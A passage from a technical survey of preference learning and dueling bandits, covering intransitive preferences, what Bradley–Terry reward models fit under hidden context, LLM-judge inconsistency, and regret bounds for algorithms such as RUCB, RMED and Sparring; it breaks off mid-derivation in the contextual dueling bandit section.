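| A | – | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.38 | – | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.51 | – | 0.48 |
| D | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.52 | – |

B beats D, D beats C and C beats B, which violates weak transitivity, while A beats all of its rivals.

A cycle with margins of one or two points may be due to chance, since margins that small take thousands of duels to resolve. If three generators were equally good, their observed majorities would form a cycle a quarter of the time, however many votes people cast. For three of the seven matrices, Gharat and colleagues required only that every pair had at least one comparison, so some entries may be based on very few votes. The evidence for the Condorcet winner in the table is stronger, because A wins at least 60% of the time against every rival. The matrices therefore support algorithms that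 assume only a Condorcet winner, but they are weak evidence that human preferences contain cycles.

### How consistent people produce inconsistent totals

Pooled preferences can break transitivity even if each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose an assistant suggests dinners to a population in which 20% of people have a peanut allergy, and the assistant doesn't know which people have it. The table gives each group's utility for each dinner.

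| Dinner | No allergy (80%) | Allergy (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut curry | 2 | −10 | −0.4 |
| Vegetable curry | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain rice | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the whole population, peanut curry beats vegetable curry 58.5% of the time and vegetable curry beats rice 73.1% of the time. Strong transitivity then requires peanut curry to beat rice at least 73.1% of the time, but it wins only 70.5% of the time. No single reward can produce these probabilities under any link function.

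The inconsistency arises because the learner averages choice probabilities instead of utilities. People with the allergy almost never choose peanut curry over any other dinner, which removes about the same share of votes from both of its matchups. Bigger disagreements between groups can produce a full cycle, as in the earlier example of three groups, each with a fixed ranking. A test on pooled votes therefore can't show whether any individual is inconsistent.

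### What the fitted reward measures

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. The paper proves that fitting a Bradley–Terry reward to preferences with hidden context ranks the options by Borda score, which is an option's average probability of beating the others.

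For a finite set of options, the result follows from the rule that expected wins equal actual wins at the best fit. If people compare every pair equally often, and we add one half to each side for an imaginary duel of $a$ with itself, the rule becomes

$$\sum_{b} \sigma(\hat r(a) - \hat r(b)) = \tfrac12 + \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b),$$

where the sum on the left includes $b = a$. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $\hat r(a)$ for every option, so an option with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward. With unequal numbers of comparisons the ranking can change, because the fit is a KL projection that depends on which pairs people compared.

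In the dinner example, the Borda scores are 0.645 for peanut curry, 0.573 for vegetable curry and 0.282 for rice, and the fitted rewards, in the same order, are 1.04, 0.83 and 0. The reward model ranks peanut curry first, although that dish has the lowest average utility. More data from the same population would only reduce the statistical uncertainty in this ranking.

The Borda ranking differs from the ranking by average utility because the link function saturates. Under a linear link, a pooled preference probability depends only on the difference in average utility, so the two rankings would match. The logistic link is nearly linear for small gaps, so they tend to differ only when some people care a great deal. Changing the allergic group's utility for peanut curry from −10 to −100 would hardly affect the votes, but it would lower the average utility from −0.4 to −18.4.

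Average utility is a debatable standard because it assumes that utilities are comparable across people. Here each person's utilities are measured relative to the noise in their choices, so someone who is very sure of a mild preference can count as much as someone who would come to serious harm. The Borda ranking doesn't solve this problem, because it depends on the same noise.

If the assistant knew about the allergy, the reward model could learn a separate reward for each group, which would solve the problem. For cases where the context is hidden, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose fitting a distribution of scores to each answer instead of a single number. Developers can then take a wide distribution as a sign that people may disagree about the answer.

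### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how severe this problem can be. They assume that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method learns. A distortion of 1 means that the learned policy always achieves the highest possible average utility. The ratio requires a meaningful zero, so utilities here run from 0 to $2B$.

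Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 4.76% of people value one special answer at 10 and a thousand other answers at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The special answer has an average utility of 0.476, five times the 0.095 of the others. But the small group almost always votes for it, which exactly offsets the large group's slight tendency to vote against it, and every pair of answers has a 50% win rate. A method given only these win rates cannot identify the special answer.

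The utilities in the example have a range of 10, so $B = 5$, and the loss is a factor of 5. Gölz and colleagues proved that when $B$ is large, no method can guarantee a distortion much below $B$. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, achieves this bound. Standard RLHF has a distortion of at least about $2B$, even with no limit on how far the policy may move from the reference policy.

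With such a limit, the fair benchmark is the best policy that also satisfies it, and the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with $B$. The distortion has no upper bound if the two answers in each pair are not independent draws from the same distribution. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens if the pairs come from the reference policy itself, which is closer to what developers do.

These are worst cases, and a real population may lose far less. But comparisons alone can't establish how much it loses, because the loss depends on preference strengths that saturation hides.

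### Separating groups of raters

Raheja and Pochhi report that pairwise comparisons can't identify types of annotators, so a developer who wants to find these groups in the data and fit a reward to each needs rankings of three or more answers.

Two populations with different preferences can split identically on every pair of answers. In the first, half the people rank three answers $a, b, c$ and the other half rank them $c, b, a$. In the second, each of the six possible rankings belongs to a sixth of the people. Every pair splits 50–50 in both, so no number of comparisons from different people can distinguish them. Rankings of all three answers would, because nobody in the first population ranks $b$ first. Several comparisons from the same person would also help, if the dataset records who made them.

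A *mixture model* avoids the problem by making assumptions about the groups. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, assume that each choice comes from one of a few components, where component $j$ has weight $\pi_j$ and its own rewards $r_j$:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sum_j \pi_j \Big[ \tfrac{\alpha_j}{2} + (1 - \alpha_j)\,\sigma\big(r_j(a) - r_j(b)\big) \Big].$$

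Here $\alpha_j$ is the chance that the choice is a coin flip. Fifty options form 1,225 pairs, but each component has only 49 independent reward gaps, so the pairs constrain the components much more tightly than in the example with three answers. In tests on simulated data, the fitting procedure recovered up to four components well but did worse with five.

Chawla and colleagues applied the model to human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose whom a runaway car should hit. The largest component covers 59% of the choices and favors children and pregnant women. A second covers 26% and favors doctors and executives over children and pregnant women, and a third covers the remaining 15%. A single ranking would hide this disagreement. However, the researchers have no independent evidence that the components correspond to real groups of people, and correlated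 noise could produce similar patterns.

### Language models as judges

LLM judges break transitivity too, though one model's judgments are a different kind of evidence from many people's votes. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare chatbots' answers to the instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark. For a given set of three chatbots, GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were non-transitive on 4–8% of instructions, most often when the three were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were non-transitive on 21–23%, close to the 25% that coin flips would produce.

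Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 chatbots after averaging GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions. The sizes of the wins were still inconsistent, so the ranking of chatbots by win rate against a fixed baseline depended on which baseline was used. Comparing every pair and fitting a Bradley–Terry model raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%.

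*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 68% non-transitivity for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of answers that belong to any group connected by cycles, rather than the share of triples that form a cycle. The paper also treats a pair as tied if the verdict changes with the order of presentation. Suppose a judge ranks 14 answers perfectly, except that it prefers the worst to the best. All 14 answers then belong to one cyclic group, although only 12 of the 364 triples, or 3%, form a cycle.

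A judge that produces few cycles can still be unreliable. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge that follows a new random ranking in each run never produces a cycle, yet its rankings change completely between runs. They had three models prioritise households for housing support and patients in emergency departments. Llama produced the fewest cycles within a run, while Qwen's rankings were the most stable between runs.

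With LLM judges, researchers can also test Luce's axiom directly, because they can choose which answers appear together. Bakshi and colleagues had four judges pick the best of three answers, then replaced one answer with a near-copy of another. If the axiom held, this would not change the odds between the two original answers that remained. But the near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it copied, raising the log-odds of the other original answer over the copied one by 0.10. Within individual prompts, the average shift was only 0.03, with an interval that included zero. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from pooling prompts, although two of the four judges also showed a clear shift within prompts.

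Chawla and colleagues tested whether noise around a single ordering could explain the inconsistencies. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks: judging jokes, deciding Moral Machine dilemmas, comparing city populations, and comparing isotope half-lives. For each triple of items, they measured how far the win rates fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. They then simulated choices from a single ordering with a flexible link and measured the shortfall in those choices.

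Every model's real shortfall was larger than the simulated one in every task, even with the wording and the order of presentation fixed. The average excess ranged from 0.0002, for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, to 0.092, for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas. Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering fits under any link, but their simulation only approximates the unknown reward differences, using differences in Borda scores.

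In most cases the mixture model predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. The components need not reflect different values. For example, two of the components for DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third among 50 cities by population, while the main one ranked it 41st, which looks like confusion about a fact.

A mixture also can't explain all of the inconsistency. OLMo 3 7B had one of the largest excesses on half-lives, 0.077, yet its fitted mixture had only one component. At the other extreme, DeepSeek-R1 14B had the equivalent of 4.9 equally weighted components on moral dilemmas. The fit was limited to five components, and the fitting procedure was less reliable with that many on simulated data.

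## Choosing pairs among a finite set of options

A learner that chooses which pairs people compare can ask mostly about the options that might be best. In the *$K$-armed dueling bandit*, the learner tries to keep its regret low over $T$ duels between $K$ options with a fixed but unknown preference matrix. It needn't assume a latent reward or a link function, but without them it isn't obvious which option counts as best.

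### Condorcet, Copeland and Borda winners

Consider four options. Each entry is the probability that the row's option beats the column's option.

| | A | B | C | D | Rivals beaten | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 3 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.10 | – | 0.50 | 0 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 | – | 0 | 0.35 |

A beats every other option, so it is the Condorcet winner. B has the highest Borda score because it beats C and D by a wide margin. A *Copeland winner* is an option that beats the largest number of rivals. At least one always exists, even when preferences form cycles, and a Condorcet winner, if there is one, is the only Copeland winner.

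With a latent reward and a strictly increasing link, all three definitions would pick the option with the highest reward. No latent reward with such a link can produce this matrix, because A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, but A beats C only 55% of the time.

*Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2013) argues for the Condorcet winner. If the goal is to serve users, and users who see both A and B tend to choose A, it shouldn't matter how the two do against C and D. The Borda winner also depends on which weak options are in the set. Without C and D, A would have the higher Borda score. But B is the better choice if the winner will face opponents drawn at random from the whole field, and every preference matrix has a Borda winner.

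A Condorcet winner often exists in practice. Zoghi and colleagues examined subsets of every size drawn from 64 ways of ranking search results. More than 97% of the subsets of each size had a Condorcet winner, but the share with a complete ordering free of cycles fell rapidly as the subsets grew. The seven matrices of votes on chatbots and on image and video generators described earlier all had a Condorcet winner too.

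If A is the target, every other option has a gap of 0.05. A duel between B and C then adds 0.05 to regret under every definition. A duel between A and B adds 0.025 to average regret, 0.05 to strong regret (the larger gap) and 0 to weak regret (the smaller). The rest of this section uses average regret unless it names another measure.

Duels that include the best option add no weak regret, so a learner can keep its weak regret bounded. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) reports that Winner Stays, an algorithm by Chen and Frazier, has an expected weak regret of order $K^2$, however long it runs. Its strong regret can grow as $K^2 + K \log T$, because every duel that includes a worse option adds to it.

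### Eliminating options one at a time

The simplest strategy is to compare every pair until the results are clear, but this takes on the order of $K^2 \log T$ duels. Early algorithms reduced the dependence on $K$ by assuming that the preferences were well ordered.

*Interleaved Filter*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, picks a reference option and compares it with all the others. It eliminates any option that clearly loses to the reference. If an option clearly beats the reference, the algorithm eliminates the reference and makes the winner the new one. Suppose it starts with C. B soon beats C and becomes the reference, and D soon loses to B. Comparing B with A then takes much longer, and A should win.

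The algorithm then plays the surviving option against itself for the remaining rounds. It requires $T$ in advance because it sets its chance of eliminating the best option to about $1/T$. Such a mistake adds at most order $T$ to the regret, so mistakes add only a constant to the expected regret.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues give the regret bound as order $(K/\Delta_{\min}) \log T$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap between the best option and any other. The proof assumes a complete ordering, strong stochastic transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality. The triangle inequality rules out an option that is much worse than the best one but hard to distinguish from a good reference option. Such an option would lead to many high-regret duels. Our matrix satisfies the triangle inequality but not strong stochastic transitivity, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

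*Beat the Mean*, by Yue and Joachims, allows a weaker form of transitivity. It compares each option with randomly chosen remaining opponents, and removes the option with the lowest win rate once the gap between the highest and lowest win rates is large enough. It also discards the results of duels against the removed option, since they don't help compare the remaining options. If an option's duel against itself counts as half a win, the true win rates in our example are 0.69 for B, 0.54 for A and 0.39 for C and D. After C and D are removed, the rates are 0.525 for A and 0.475 for B, so A wins.

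The procedure has to remove the lowest option rather than everything that trails the leader, because A trails B by a wide margin at the start. The best option never has the lowest true score, because scores within the remaining group always average one half and a Condorcet winner's score is always above that. But its margin over the lowest option may be small, so noise can still cause the algorithm to remove it.

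To guard against this, Beat the Mean takes a parameter $\gamma \ge 1$, which measures how far the preferences depart from strong transitivity. If $a$ is the best option and $a \succ b \succ c$, then $\gamma$ times the margin of $P(a \succ c)$ over one half must be at least as large as the margins of $P(a \succ b)$ and $P(b \succ c)$. In our example, A beats C by 0.05 and B beats C by 0.4, so $\gamma$ must be at least 8. (The tie between C and D also violates the strict ordering that the proof assumes.)

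The regret bound contains a factor of $\gamma^7$, which is about 2 million for $\gamma = 8$. In Zoghi and colleagues' experiments on search rankers, the required $\gamma$ was 4.85 for 16 rankers and 47.3 for 64. A developer has to supply $\gamma$ without knowing the matrix. If it is too low, the algorithm can settle on the Borda winner, and if it is too high, the algorithm explores far more than necessary.

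### Relative Upper Confidence Bound, step by step

Zoghi and colleagues' own algorithm, *Relative Upper Confidence Bound* (RUCB), assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists, and it doesn't need to know $T$. For each pair, it keeps an optimistic estimate of the preference probability,

$$u(a, b) = \frac{w_{ab}}{n_{ab}} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{n_{ab}}},$$

where $t$ is the current round, $n_{ab}$ is the number of duels between $a$ and $b$ so far, $w_{ab}$ is the number that $a$ won, and $\alpha$ is a constant above one half. The second term shrinks as the pair gets more duels and grows slowly while the pair waits. Pairs with no duels get a high value. Each round then has three steps:

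1. Put every option whose estimates $u(a, b)$ are at least one half against all opponents into a pool of possible winners, and pick a champion from the pool at random.
2. Pick as challenger the option $b$ with the highest $u(b, \text{champion})$. The champion's estimate against itself is exactly one half.
3. Hold the duel and update the counts.

The algorithm uses optimistic estimates of the champion's chances of winning when it forms the pool, and of the challengers' chances when it picks one. It therefore compares an option with itself only if every other option's chance of beating it is below 50%, even when estimated optimistically.

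To illustrate with our matrix and $\alpha = 0.51$, suppose that observed win rates match the true ones and that C is the first champion. Every option starts in the pool. After a few duels B has the best record against C, so B keeps returning as challenger. C drops out of the pool when $0.1 + \sqrt{0.51 \ln t / n}$ falls below 0.5, which takes about 22 duels against B if $t = 1{,}000$. D drops out the same way.

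B can drop out only by losing to A. Its estimate against A stays above one half until $0.45 + \sqrt{0.51 \ln t / n} < 0.5$. At $t = 1{,}000$ that would take about 1,400 duels between them, so B is still in the pool. A is usually the challenger when B is the champion. When A is the champion, it faces B, C and D in turn.

After roughly 5,300 rounds, A's record against all three rivals is good enough that its own value of one half is the highest, and RUCB starts to pair A with itself. The thresholds rise with $\ln t$, so RUCB still returns to the other options, but less and less often. By round one million, it has compared A with each rival about 2,800 times and has a total regret of about 211. Playing any other option throughout would have given a regret of 50,000.

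Zoghi and colleagues initially proved a regret bound of order $K^2 \log T$. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015) describes a later version that reduced the factor in front of $\log T$ from $K^2$ to $K$. In Zoghi and colleagues' search experiments, RUCB had a fifth to a tenth of the regret of the best earlier algorithm that also assumed only a Condorcet winner.

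### How few duels can suffice

RUCB compares A with C about 2,800 times by round one million, although a few dozen duels between B and C were enough to show that C isn't the Condorcet winner. Komiyama and colleagues worked out how much regret a learner could avoid by choosing better opponents.

To rule out option $i$, a learner needs evidence that $i$ loses to at least one other option. The evidence from one duel with $j$ depends on how far $P(i \succ j)$ is from one half, which we can measure with the KL divergence between a biased coin and a fair one:

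$$d(p, \tfrac12) = p \log(2p) + (1 - p)\log\big(2(1-p)\big).$$

An algorithm that keeps its regret low on every matrix with a Condorcet winner must make the chance of wrongly ruling out $i$ roughly as small as $1/T$. This takes about $\log T / d(P(i \succ j), \tfrac12)$ duels with $j$. Each of these duels costs the average of the two options' gaps $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$. The cheapest choice of opponent for each option gives the lower bound

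$$\liminf_{T \to \infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}[R(T)]}{\log T} \;\ge\; \sum_{i \ne a^*} \; \min_{j:\, P(j \succ i) > 1/2} \; \frac{\Delta_i + \Delta_j}{2\, d\big(P(i \succ j), \tfrac12\big)},$$

where $R(T)$ is the regret after $T$ rounds and $a^*$ is the Condorcet winner, with $\Delta_{a^*} = 0$. The proof changes the matrix just enough to make $i$ the Condorcet winner. If the algorithm had compared $i$ with stronger options much less often than the bound requires, it couldn't tell the two matrices apart, and its regret on the changed matrix would be too high.

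In our example, $d(0.45, \tfrac12) \approx 0.0050$ and $d(0.1, \tfrac12) \approx 0.37$. The table shows what it takes to rule out each option when $T$ is one million.

| Option to rule out | Opponent | Duels needed | Regret per duel | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 2,758 | 0.025 | 69 |
| C or D | A | 2,758 | 0.025 | 69 |
| C or D | B | 38 | 0.05 | 1.9 |

A duel between B and C adds twice as much regret as one between A and C, because neither option is the best, but it gives about 73 times as much evidence. The plan with the least regret therefore compares A with B, and B with C and D, for a total regret of about 73. Comparing A with all three would bring the total to about 207.

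Komiyama and colleagues' algorithm, *Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence* (RMED), adds up each option's evidence of losing, $\sum_j n_{ij}\, d(\hat p_{ij}, \tfrac12)$, over the opponents that have beaten it at least half the time. Here $\hat p_{ij}$ is the share of duels that $i$ has won against $j$. It keeps testing $i$ until this sum exceeds the smallest such sum by about $\log t$. The versions differ in how they choose opponents:

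- RMED1 mostly uses the option that currently looks best. It matches the lower bound only if the Condorcet winner is the cheapest opponent for every other option. On our matrix its leading term is nearly three times too large.
- RMED2FH first compares all pairs a few times, estimates the cheapest opponents, and then sticks with them. It matches the lower bound in general, but it has to know $T$.
- RMED2 updates its choice of opponents as it goes and doesn't need $T$. Komiyama and colleagues believe it is also optimal but haven't proved it.

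Choosing opponents more carefully rarely reduces regret by much. On data from a search engine with six rankers, the Condorcet winner was always the opponent that led to the least regret, and on a 16-ranker dataset, other choices would have reduced regret by less than 1.2% on average. On every dataset except an artificial one with a strong cycle below the winner, RMED1 beat the other versions and had less than half the regret of RUCB. Knowing that the options form a complete ordering doesn't change the lower bound, so it can't improve the leading term of the regret.

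*Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) replaces optimistic estimates with random ones. Its algorithm keeps a probability distribution for each entry of the preference matrix and draws a random matrix in each round. The champion is the option that beats the most opponents in that draw. A second, independent draw determines the challenger.

Wu and Liu combine sampling with confidence bounds, because sampling alone can favor the wrong option for a long time. In their example, the Condorcet winner beats every other option with probability 0.501, while a second option loses to the winner but always beats the rest. The second option tends to collect more wins in the random draws, so it can remain champion for a long time. With confidence bounds, the algorithm eventually rules it out because it loses to the Condorcet winner.

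If there is a Condorcet winner, the regret is of order $K \log T + K^2 \log\log T$. The algorithm also works when there is only a Copeland winner, with a bound of order $K^2 \log T$. The proofs assume that no two options tie exactly, so they don't cover our matrix.

### Turning duels into ordinary bandits

Researchers had studied ordinary bandits for decades before anyone defined the dueling version, so reusing the existing algorithms would be convenient. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) proposes three ways to do this, assuming latent rewards between 0 and 1 and a linear link.

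The first, *Doubler*, splits time into blocks that double in length. Within a block, it draws the left option from a fixed distribution, while an ordinary bandit algorithm chooses the right option and receives a reward of 1 if that option wins. If the left options have an average reward of $m$, the right option $b$ wins with probability $(1 + r(b) - m)/2$. This is the option's reward, halved and shifted by a constant, so the algorithm faces a standard bandit problem. In the next block, Doubler draws the left option from those the right side played in this one. Doubler works even with infinitely many options, but for finite sets its regret bound grows as $\log^2 T$, compared with $\log T$ for a standard bandit algorithm.

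*MultiSBM* removes the extra logarithm by running $K$ bandit algorithms, one for each possible left option. The left option's algorithm chooses the right option, which becomes the left option in the next round. As the best option's algorithm improves, it chooses the best option more often, so that option also appears on the left more often.

*Sparring* has two bandit algorithms choose one option each and rewards whichever wins. It did best in Ailon and colleagues' experiments, but they couldn't prove a bound for fixed preferences. Each algorithm's chance of winning depends on what the other plays, so neither gets the stable rewards that standard proofs require.

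Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, solved this problem by using bandit algorithms that can cope with rewards that change arbitrarily. They needed no latent reward or link function. Suppose the two players choose $x$ and $y$, and each suffers a loss of 1 if its option loses. Exactly one player loses, so the losses add up to 1. If each player had instead played some fixed option $k$ against its opponent's choice, the expected losses would have been $1 - P(k \succ y)$ and $1 - P(k \succ x)$. The players' combined regret is therefore

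$$1 - \big[2 - P(k \succ x) - P(k \succ y)\big] = \big[P(k \succ x) - \tfrac12\big] + \big[P(k \succ y) - \tfrac12\big],$$

which is twice the average dueling regret against $k$. For example, if one player picks B and the other picks C, their regrets against A are −0.35 and 0.45. Half the sum is 0.05, as it should be.

With a bandit algorithm by Zimmert and Seldin on each side, this gives two guarantees at once. When the preference matrix is fixed and has a Condorcet winner, the expected regret is at most

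$$\sum_{i \ne a^*} \frac{4\log T + 12}{\Delta_i} + 4 \log T + \frac{1}{\Delta_{\min}} + \tfrac32\sqrt{K} + 8.$$

The expected regret against the best fixed option is at most $4\sqrt{KT} + 1$ for any sequence of preference matrices, even one an adversary chooses. The algorithm requires no advance information about the situation. If cycles in the preferences rule out a Condorcet winner, the options it plays approach a von Neumann winner on average.

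The two rates are consistent. If every gap is $\Delta$, the regret is at most $\Delta T$, and the first guarantee limits it to roughly $K \log T / \Delta$. The smaller of these bounds is largest when $\Delta$ is about $\sqrt{K \log T / T}$, where both are about $\sqrt{K T \log T}$. The second guarantee removes the logarithm. Earlier bounds that assumed only a Condorcet winner contained either a factor of $K^2$ or a term in $1/\Delta_{\min}^2$, and the latter allows a worst-case regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

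Saha and Gaillard call the rate $\sum_i \log T / \Delta_i$ optimal, and no algorithm can improve on it for every matrix with given gaps. On a particular matrix, though, it can be far higher than the regret an algorithm needs to incur. For our four options and a million rounds, their formula gives about 4,120, while Komiyama and colleagues' lower bound is about 73. Much of the difference comes from the constants in the proof, and the rest arises because the formula doesn't account for how little regret it takes to rule out C and D by comparing them with B. In experiments with ten options, Saha and Gaillard's algorithm generally had lower regret than RUCB, RMED and Double Thompson Sampling.

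### Why Borda regret grows faster

If the Borda winner is the target, the regret of a duel is the highest Borda score minus the average Borda score of the two options. In our example, comparing B with itself now has zero regret, while comparing A with itself has a regret of 0.2.

Zoghi and colleagues point out that a learner can find a Borda winner with an ordinary bandit algorithm by testing each option against random opponents, since an option's average win rate is its Borda score. However, the random opponents are often bad options, and showing them adds to the learner's regret.

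Suppose B has a close rival, E. The two beat each other equally often, but E beats C and D slightly more often than B does. Duels between B and E can't show which is better, so the learner has to compare both with C and D, even though it already knows those are poor options. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) identifies this as the reason Borda regret is harder to control.

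If the Borda scores of the best two options differ by $\Delta$, telling them apart takes about $1/\Delta^2$ duels. Each duel may add a constant amount of regret however small $\Delta$ is, so the total regret can be about $1/\Delta^2$. With Condorcet regret, a duel between the best option and one with a gap of $\Delta$ adds only $\Delta/2$, for a total of about $1/\Delta$.

Finding the winner among $K$ options adds about $K/\Delta^2$ to the regret, while not finding it adds up to $\Delta T$. These are equal when $\Delta = (K/T)^{1/3}$, which gives a worst-case regret of order $K^{1/3} T^{2/3}$. Saha and colleagues prove that this is the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, when preferences can change arbitrarily from round to round. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) proves that the $T^{2/3}$ growth remains even when preferences never change.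 For four options and a million rounds, $K^{1/3} T^{2/3}$ is about 15,900, compared with 2,000 for $\sqrt{KT}$.

### What one bit costs

A dueling algorithm can also solve an ordinary bandit problem, which limits how well any dueling algorithm can do. Suppose the options pay rewards of 0 or 1, and $r(a)$ is the chance that $a$ pays 1. To simulate a duel between $a$ and $b$, we play both and declare the one with the higher reward the winner, tossing a coin if they are equal. Then $a$ wins with probability

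$$r(a)\big(1 - r(b)\big) + \tfrac12\Big[r(a)r(b) + \big(1 - r(a)\big)\big(1 - r(b)\big)\Big] = \frac{1 + r(a) - r(b)}{2},$$

which is the linear link. The two plays together fall short of the best reward by twice the average shortfall of the duel. A dueling algorithm with regret far below $\sqrt{KT}$ in reward units would therefore yield an ordinary bandit algorithm that breaks a known lower bound.

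In *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces*, Sharma, Jain and colleagues (2026) apply a reduction in this direction to options in a continuous space, where nearby options have similar rewards. They show that every dueling algorithm yields a numeric-reward algorithm with exactly twice the regret. Their own dueling algorithm compares each region of the space with a common reference option, which puts results from different regions on the same scale. Its regret matches the best rate for numeric rewards up to logarithmic factors.

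So under the linear link, receiving one bit per duel instead of a numeric reward changes the constants in the regret but not how it grows with $T$, apart from logarithms. Suppose two options give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. Over a million rounds, an ordinary bandit algorithm has to play the worse one about 680 times, for a regret of 68. In a dueling bandit with the same rewards, the better option wins 55% of the time. The learner then needs about 2,760 exploratory duels, four times as many rounds, with an average shortfall of 0.05, which doubles the regret to about 138.

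This comparison favours duels because the numeric reward in the example, like the outcome of a duel, is a single noisy bit. If the learner observed the same averages with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, about 28 plays of the worse option would be enough, a hundredth of the number of duels. The theorems therefore don't imply that a duel is nearly as informative as a precise measurement.

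### Repeatable and safe exploration

Developers may also want an algorithm to choose the same pairs each time it runs on the same preferences. Otherwise, a few noisy answers can make two runs diverge and produce different datasets, which makes the results hard to audit. *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Saha and colleagues, 2026) requires two runs that use the same internal random numbers but receive fresh human answers to choose the same pair in every round, with probability at least $1 - q$. Its algorithms build on Beat the Mean and round each win rate to a shared random grid, so that small differences between runs usually disappear.

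Replicability greatly increases the regret bound. Under strong stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality, the bound is of order $(K^2/q^2)\sum_i 1/\Delta_i$, up to logarithms. With ten options and $q = 0.05$, the factor in front of the sum is 40,000. Replicable algorithms for numeric rewards have a similar factor, so learning from duels adds little to the increase in this case. Under the weaker form of transitivity that Beat the Mean allows, the factor rises to $\gamma^8 K^4/q^2$, and it is still unknown whether any algorithm can avoid this rise.

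Protecting users from bad options during learning can require a much smaller sacrifice. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, assume that a developer already has a trusted baseline. They score each option by its probability of beating the best one. Counting only the better option in each pair, they require the running total of scores to stay at or above a fraction $1 - \alpha$ of the baseline's total. When the learner can't guarantee this, it has to show the baseline. Their algorithm then pairs the baseline with an informative option, because comparing it with itself would provide no information. The second option can't break the requirement, since only the better one counts.

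The results apply to options described by features, with preferences that follow a Bradley–Terry model. In the linear case, the safety requirement adds a term to the regret bound, and this term doesn't grow with $T$. It scales as $1/\alpha^2$, so cutting the permitted loss $\alpha$ from 10% to 1% makes it a hundred times larger.

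## Choosing pairs when options have features

The regret bounds for finite sets grow with the number of options, so they guarantee nothing useful for a language model, which can produce more answers to a prompt than anyone could compare. They also apply only when the best option stays the same, but the best answer depends on the prompt. *Contextual dueling bandits* address both problems by describing each option with features.

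In each round the learner sees a context $x$ and a list of options. Each option $a$ comes with a vector $\phi(x,a)$ of $d$ numbers, which might come from the last layer of a pretrained language model. The usual assumption is that the reward is linear, $r(x,a) = \theta^\top \phi(x,a)$, with the same unknown weights $\theta$ in every round. The Bradley–Terry model then gives

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma(\theta^\top z), \qquad z = \phi(x,a) - \phi(x,b).$$

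The learner has only $d$ weights to estimate, and a comparison on one prompt also provides information about answers to other prompts.

### Estimating the weights and their uncertainty

The maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ comes from logistic regression on the feature differences, as in a linear reward model. To decide what to compare next, the learner also has to know how wrong $\hat\theta$ could be about each pair. It therefore keeps a matrix $V = \lambda I + \sum_s z_s z_s^\top$, which records the directions in which past pairs differed. With high probability, the estimated reward gap for a pair with feature difference $z$ is off by at most

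$$w(z) = c\,\kappa \sqrt{d \log T}\;\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\kappa = 1/\sigma'(2B)$ again allows for saturation. The weights that stay within these limits for every $z$ form the *confidence set*.

Suppose answers have two features, accuracy and length, and $\lambda = 1$. After 100 comparisons between answers that differ by 1 in accuracy and have the same length, the last square root is about 0.1 for another such pair. It is 1 for a pair that differs by 1 in length only, so the uncertainty about that pair is about ten times as large.

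### From a selection rule to a regret bound

A simple rule first picks the option $a$ with the highest estimated reward. It then picks the option $b$ with the best optimistic chance of beating $a$, by maximizing $\hat\theta^\top(\phi(x,b) - \phi(x,a)) + w(b,a)$, where $w(b,a)$ is the uncertainty about that pair. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) uses this rule with neural networks, and *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses it with both neural networks and linear rewards.

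This rule limits the regret of each round. If $a^*$ is the best option and the confidence set contains the true weights, then

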